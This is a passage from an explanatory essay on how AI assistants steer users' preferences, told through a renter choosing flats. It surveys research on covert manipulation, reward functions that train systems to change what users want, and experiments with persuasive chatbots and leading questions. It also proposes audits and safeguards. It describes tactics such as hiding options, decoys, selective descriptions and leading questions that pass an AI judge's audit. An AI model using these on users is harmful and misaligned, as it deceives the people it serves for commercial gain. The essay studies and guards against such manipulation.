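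Requiring approval both before and after would still rule out the programme in India if the women had refused it. It would also allow some changes that look clearly wrong. Suppose the renter asks a letting agent to broaden their ideas, and the agent hides every quiet flat because flats in lively districts earn a higher commission. The renter comes to want a lively district and is pleased with the result. They approved at both stages, but only because they didn't know about the hidden flats.

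The natural fix is to ask whether the renter would approve of the change if they knew how it came about. This test also relies on informed preferences, but it requires much less information. The renter needs to know which flats they saw, who picked them and why, rather than what every possible life would be like. If they would object on learning about the commission, the change fails the test, however much they like the new district.

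Even this version can't settle the most extreme cases. The person who takes the pill may know exactly how it works both before and after, and still disapprove before and approve after. The same could be true of someone who becomes a vampire. The earlier and later selves share too few values to have a common standard, and neither has an obvious right to overrule the other. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the ends by which we judge a person's life mustn't be "completely alien" to that person's own. This intuition doesn't clearly favor the earlier self, because once the pill has worked, the new ends aren't alien to the person who has them.

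Most changes of mind about a flat are much smaller. A renter who first asked for quiet and now wants the lively district still wants to sleep well, see friends and have some money left at the end of the month. They can judge the change by those goals, which the viewings didn't affect. If they know that they stopped seeing quiet flats after the first day, and still think the lively district would serve those goals better, there is little reason to hold them to the first request. If the district's only advantage is that they have started to like it, they would learn more from a few nights in a rented room there than from another round of listings.

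## How a choice of options can steer the user

A letting agent can steer a renter without lying about any flat, by hiding the quiet ones. An AI assistant that finds twenty suitable flats and shows three can do the same, and the renter usually can't tell what the other seventeen were like.

### Steering without a false statement

Suppose six of the twenty flats are on quiet streets, and five others are in new buildings whose owners pay the assistant's developer a commission. The assistant could leave out all six quiet flats, so the renter concludes they can't afford a quiet street. It could show one quiet flat, but only after the renter has started to favour a new one. It could add a decoy, a slightly worse new flat that makes another new flat look good. Or, without saying anything false, it could write a warm paragraph about each new flat and describe the quiet one only as "second floor,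 older building, no lift".

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about recent plane crashes. The crashes happened, but the listener gets a false idea of the danger. A shortlist can mislead in a similar way, because people tend to treat it as representative of what is available.

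But the assistant has to leave out seventeen flats whatever its motives, so leaving flats out can't be wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on how the assistant picked the three and what the renter knows about that.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. By contrast, people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them. Persuasion offers reasons they can examine, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option.

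Carroll and colleagues doubt that one definition will do for AI systems. They identify four features that definitions draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward the system gets in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind.
- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
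- **Harm:** people end up worse off than if the system hadn't acted.

Here is how five ways of picking three flats out of twenty might fare.

| How the assistant picks | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the request, and it says so | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Highest commission, without saying so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the flats |
| Highest commission, and it says so | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends on the flats |
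| New buildings, because training rewarded it for satisfied renters | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the flats |
| Near parks, for the renter's health, without saying so | Depends on training | Yes | Yes | Perhaps none |

Covertness is hard to judge. In the third row, the renter knows about the commission but may not know that six quiet flats were available. Carroll and colleagues ask what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert, and doubt that one answer fits every case. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, a developer could disclose its selection rule deep in its terms of service and claim that nothing was hidden.

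Intent is hard to establish by looking inside a system, but an auditor can test for it from outside. If the auditor changes which flats pay commission and the shortlist changes to match, the assistant is selecting for commission. This test wouldn't work for the fourth row, where nobody pays anything. In that case, the auditor could make new buildings scarce and see whether the assistant starts promoting another kind of flat that is easy to find.

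A system with an incentive to manipulate users may never learn to act on it. A language model may also manipulate users without any incentive, by imitating manipulative sales talk from its training data.

Whether the user is harmed depends on what the outcome is compared with, and someone has to choose that comparison. The renter might be worse off than if they had seen all twenty flats, but better off than if they had seen three at random or used a rival's website. In the last row, the user might be healthier and still object to the assistant deciding this for them. Similarly, Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, but accept that the benefits might justify it.

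Their definition doesn't clearly cover leaving options out. A decoy exploits a known weakness in how people compare options, whereas leaving out the quiet flats relies only on the renter not seeing the full list. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine has coercive power if its users depend on it and it hides results for its own ends. But people normally know when they are being coerced, and this renter doesn't know that any flats have been removed. Hiding flats combines the restriction of coercion with the secrecy of manipulation, so a definition that separates the two may not cover it.

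Susser and colleagues object to manipulation mainly because it threatens people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by experiment that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This matters less for the renter's complaint, because even a renter who lost no autonomy can object that the assistant appeared to choose flats for their benefit while choosing them for the developer's.

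### When the assistant can change the standard that judges it

The fourth assistant in the table is the least familiar case, because nobody planned to steer anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how such steering can arise.

In a standard Markov decision process, the usual model for training an AI system to act over time, the system's actions change its situation and a fixed reward function scores the results. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, actions can also change the person who does the scoring. The model has five parts: the possible situations S, the person's possible states of mind Θ, the system's actions A, a reward function R for each state of mind, and a transition rule

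T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This gives the probability of the next situation s and the next state of mind θ, given the current ones and the system's action a. A state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The total score is

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

and somebody has to decide which θ to use. It could be the person's state of mind at the start, at the end or at each step.

Suppose a renter starts out wanting a quiet street. If the assistant shows a wide range of homes, the renter still wants a quiet street. If it shows only new buildings, the renter comes to want a new building. If it shows a wide range of homes with indoor noise readings, the renter learns that good windows matter more than the street.

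| What the assistant shows | What the renter then wants | Gets what they now want | Gets a quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide menu | A quiet street | 50% | 50% |
| New buildings only | A new building | 90% | 20% |
| Wide menu with noise readings | A well-insulated flat | 80% | 30% |

If we score the assistant by the renter's final preferences, it scores highest by showing only new buildings. Leading the renter to want something easy to provide earns a better score than satisfying their original preference. Training that rewards satisfied renters is enough to teach the assistant this strategy, provided it has tried limiting the options often enough to learn that doing so increases its reward.

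Scoring by initial preferences reverses the order. The narrow menu now comes last, and the wide menu with noise readings scores 30%, compared with 50% for the wide menu alone. The assistant would therefore score best by withholding the readings, even though they would help the renter sleep. Most people would probably want the renter to see the readings, but neither score selects that option.

Recording the initial wish as "sleep well" instead of "a quiet street" would help, since the noise readings serve that goal. This is a practical reason to ask for what Keeney calls fundamental objectives. But asking for them helps only when the underlying goal stays the same, and people sometimes learn that they had the wrong goal.

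Relying on initial preferences can also fail in less obvious ways. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Another problem is that "initial" preferences are just the ones the assistant records first. If it first records the renter's preferences after a week of looking at new buildings, it will protect the wish that the narrow set of options created.

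Judging each step by the person's preferences at that step can reward an AI system for steering them. In another of their examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 but, once converted, rates each further exposure at +100, so the gains outweigh the initial loss from the third step onward. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but can't return. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any the system could achieve without it, changing the person becomes the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead. Making systems short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem, because clickbait scores well immediately and damages trust only later.

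Current training methods roughly resemble these scoring rules. Training recommender systems on clicks is close to step-by-step scoring. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final scoring, since people judge a response after it has affected them. Kim and colleagues avoid the question in the discovery reward used to train DiscoverLLM by assuming that an assistant can bring up only wishes users already lean towards.

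Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Suppose the renter would find a quiet street 40% of the time without help. ParetoUD would then rule out not only the narrow menu (20%) but also the noise readings (30%). In many settings, it would prevent the system from doing anything.

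Their model also scores only situations and actions, so it can express what people think about a change in their own preferences only indirectly. A renter might welcome learning about windows but resent having flats hidden from them, and the endorsement criterion depends on this distinction. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that future versions could let people evaluate the changes in their preferences themselves.

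### How far AI recommendations shift choices

These examples show that steering can be profitable, but they don't show how well it works on people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular readers of eBooks. Each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

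| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

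The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who talked to the secretive one reported any bias.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. People did not choose them significantly more often with the chatbot that did this than with the search page, so most of the influence came from what the chatbots said. In the main persuasion condition, the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, while the other books got flat summaries or warnings. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives, but this is only an association because the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used. The chatbots rarely made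 things up, which suggests that selective description can produce most of the influence without lies.

When sponsored books were labeled, the share of people choosing one was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The groups with and without labels took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. More than half of the people who had been told about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

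Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people. They may be right, but a single dollar is a crude test, and all the books came from lists of readers' favourites, so being steered from one to another may not have mattered much to people. Either way, an evaluation based on final satisfaction would not have revealed a problem with a chatbot that led people to choose sponsored books nearly three times as often as the search page did.

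After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked people again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, perhaps because they had noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

People would probably think harder about signing a lease than about buying a book. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) used imaginary scenarios with more serious consequences than a book purchase. The 233 participants faced either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to deal with a conflict. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI agent. Some agents tried to help, some secretly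 aimed to promote a harmful option, and some had the same hidden aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper's results and abstract give different numbers). Giving an agent tactics as well as a hidden aim added little to these rates, so a developer wouldn't need expertise in psychology to build a manipulative agent.

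Most participants still called the manipulative agents helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, but in the financial scenarios, 13% of participants with the simpler manipulative agent and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of them. No real money was at stake, so some participants may have followed the agent's advice more readily than they would outside the study.

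Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) finds in browsing records that after an assistant mentions a brand, people with no visible earlier interest in it search for it, visit its site or go to a retailer. The study can't rule out that something else in the session prompted both the mention and the visit.

In both experiments, the researchers instructed the systems to steer people. The results show what a developer could do with a chatbot, not how often assistants steer people without such instructions.

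### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Like Carroll and colleagues, they treat preferences as something the system's actions affect. They also track the person's beliefs, and separate the AI system's actions from designers' choices about presentation, such as the number of flats on a page. They think the system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits. The last column applies each limit to the menu of new buildings.

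| Limit | What it requires | Would it stop the narrow menu? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values | Only if a new building conflicts with something else the renter values |
| Reflective endorsement | People should accept what happened, judged by their preferences at the end | No, because the renter now likes new buildings |
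| Bounded influence | Don't move preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone | Yes, if the comparison is with a wide menu |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate | Yes, if the renter now thinks quiet flats are unaffordable |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want | Probably |

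Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by final satisfaction, because users judge a change in their preferences by the preferences it produced. The proposal therefore relies on the other limits to catch successful manipulation.

Bounded influence is the most direct of these. If θₜ stands for the person's expected preferences with the assistant at time t, and θ⁰ₜ for their expected preferences under some reference policy, it requires

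Σ d(θₜ, θ⁰ₜ) ≤ B

where d measures the distance between the two and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies at every step. But distance doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation. A renter who hears the bar downstairs at two in the morning may change their mind completely in ten seconds, and an assistant that arranged the visit would have used up its whole allowance.

Epistemic integrity looks more promising as a limit for shortlists, because the problem with the narrow menu is that it gave the renter a false belief about the market, which led them to give up on quiet. An assistant can check for this by asking them to guess how many of the twenty flats are on quiet streets. The limit would allow the noise readings, which make the renter's beliefs more accurate. But it would also allow a glowing description that changes what the renter wants without changing any factual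 belief.

Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a starting point and leave much of it open, including how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and what to compare it with. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have turned out without the system is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Whoever decides these details will have a lot of power over what the assistant may do, and a developer that earns commissions has a reason to choose ones that allow more influence.

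Strict limits also have a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues build on this proposal to model whole populations, and describe a "trust trap" in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even when neither has kept up with changing conditions. An assistant that never changed anyone's preferences could leave many people in that position.

### If no menu is neutral

A developer might reply that steering people is unavoidable. Kanwal and Tran themselves argue that systems that structure interaction are never neutral, and supporters of nudging have long made the same point about how cafeterias arrange food. An assistant that shows someone flats has to put one of them first, and an assistant that asks for preferences first still steers the person by choosing what to ask.

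An assistant can steer a user through the options it includes in a question. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but the first pair is much better on another feature and the second is much more comfortable. An assistant trying to sell the second pair asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about comfort says comfort. So does a shopper who cares mostly about the omitted feature, since comfort matters more to them than battery life. The assistant then picks the second pair for both shoppers, although the first would be better for the one who cares mostly about the omitted feature.

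Li ran 40 such cases with a language model asking the questions. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li instructed the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve simulated shoppers got a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none got a better one. The recommender had no information about which product was sponsored. Telling the questioning model that the platform would benefit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, had no effect.

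These shoppers had fixed preferences, so the questions misled the recommender but did not change what the shoppers wanted. A question about comfort might also make a real person care more about it. The cases all followed one simple template, and real shoppers could mention the missing feature without being asked.

The developer is right that neither order is neutral, but that doesn't excuse every choice of menu or question. The assistant has to list some flat first, but it doesn't have to be the one with the highest commission. We can compare ways of choosing by whose interests they serve and by whether the renter could notice their influence and correct for it. A shortlist sorted by rent also influences the renter, who can nevertheless see how it's sorted and ask for a different order.

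### What the law prohibits

European law covers only some of this steering. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, but they are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

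According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. So it could cover an assistant that learned in training to show narrow menus. But DLA Piper (2025) explains that the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and practices unlikely to cause significant harm. If our renter were moving to Dublin and a biased shortlist cost them an extra €50 a month, the ban would probably not apply. It might apply if the assistant steered someone into a lease they couldn't afford.

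That leaves other laws and developers' restraint to limit a lot of commercial steering. This restraint may not last, because Salvi and colleagues report that major companies that once described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to keep a record of the renter's first answer. If the renter's word "quiet" hadn't been recorded, nobody could tell that the narrow set of options had changed anything. Sabour and colleagues could measure the shift towards harmful options only because they had ratings from before the conversation. A leading first question can bias that first answer, so the assistant should begin with an open question and let the renter add anything that its later questions missed.

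The assistant can also say how it picked the shortlist. The eBook experiment gives little reason to rely on a "Sponsored" label alone. It would be more useful to tell the renter what they are missing, such as "I chose these three from twenty. Six of the others are on quieter streets, and the owners of two of these three pay us." Nobody has tested whether this works better, but unlike a label, it would correct the renter's false belief that quiet flats are unaffordable. With only twenty flats, the assistant could also link to the whole list. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a related interface that discloses manipulative tactics to users, and uses shifts in their beliefs to judge whether disclosure reduces the tactics' effect.

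Showing varied options makes it harder for an assistant to create a wish by leaving out the alternatives. For example, an assistant showing a renter three flats could make sure that at least one fits the original request and one differs from the others in some important way. The assistant could still steer the renter by describing the flats selectively. Giving a quiet flat one dull line can make quiet look worse than leaving the flat out would.

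Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims. Li's experiment shows that the questions must be separated from those aims too, since a recommender with no information about sponsorship still favoured the sponsored product. Audits can also miss the problem. An AI judge in the experiment rated all twenty of the slanted conversations it examined as consistent, because each recommendation followed from the shopper's answer. It detected the bias when it assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off. Auditors should therefore check what the assistant asked and left out, as well as whether its recommendations followed from the answers.

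A developer with many users can get the best evidence of steering by varying the options at random. It could give a small share of renters a shortlist drawn at random from the suitable flats, then compare what they want afterwards with what other renters want. If 30% of renters with normal shortlists ended up asking for a new building, against 20% of those with random ones, about 300 renters in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A helpful shortlist also changes what people want, so this difference wouldn't prove that the normal shortlists were bad. The developer could run a sharper test by randomly varying which flats pay commission. If renters come to prefer the same flat more often when it pays commission, its qualities can't explain the increase. These tests measure the average effect across many people, so they can't show whether the assistant steered a particular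 renter. Random shortlists also give some people worse suggestions, so a developer should tell users that it runs such tests.

Finally, the assistant can ask again later, ideally a few days after the viewings but before the renter signs anything. Even if the renter still wants the same thing, that may be because they were shown a narrow range of flats. Most of the readers who had kept a promoted book still wanted it after learning about the promotion. So before asking again, the assistant should explain how it chose the flats and show the renter their first answer and some of the flats it left out.
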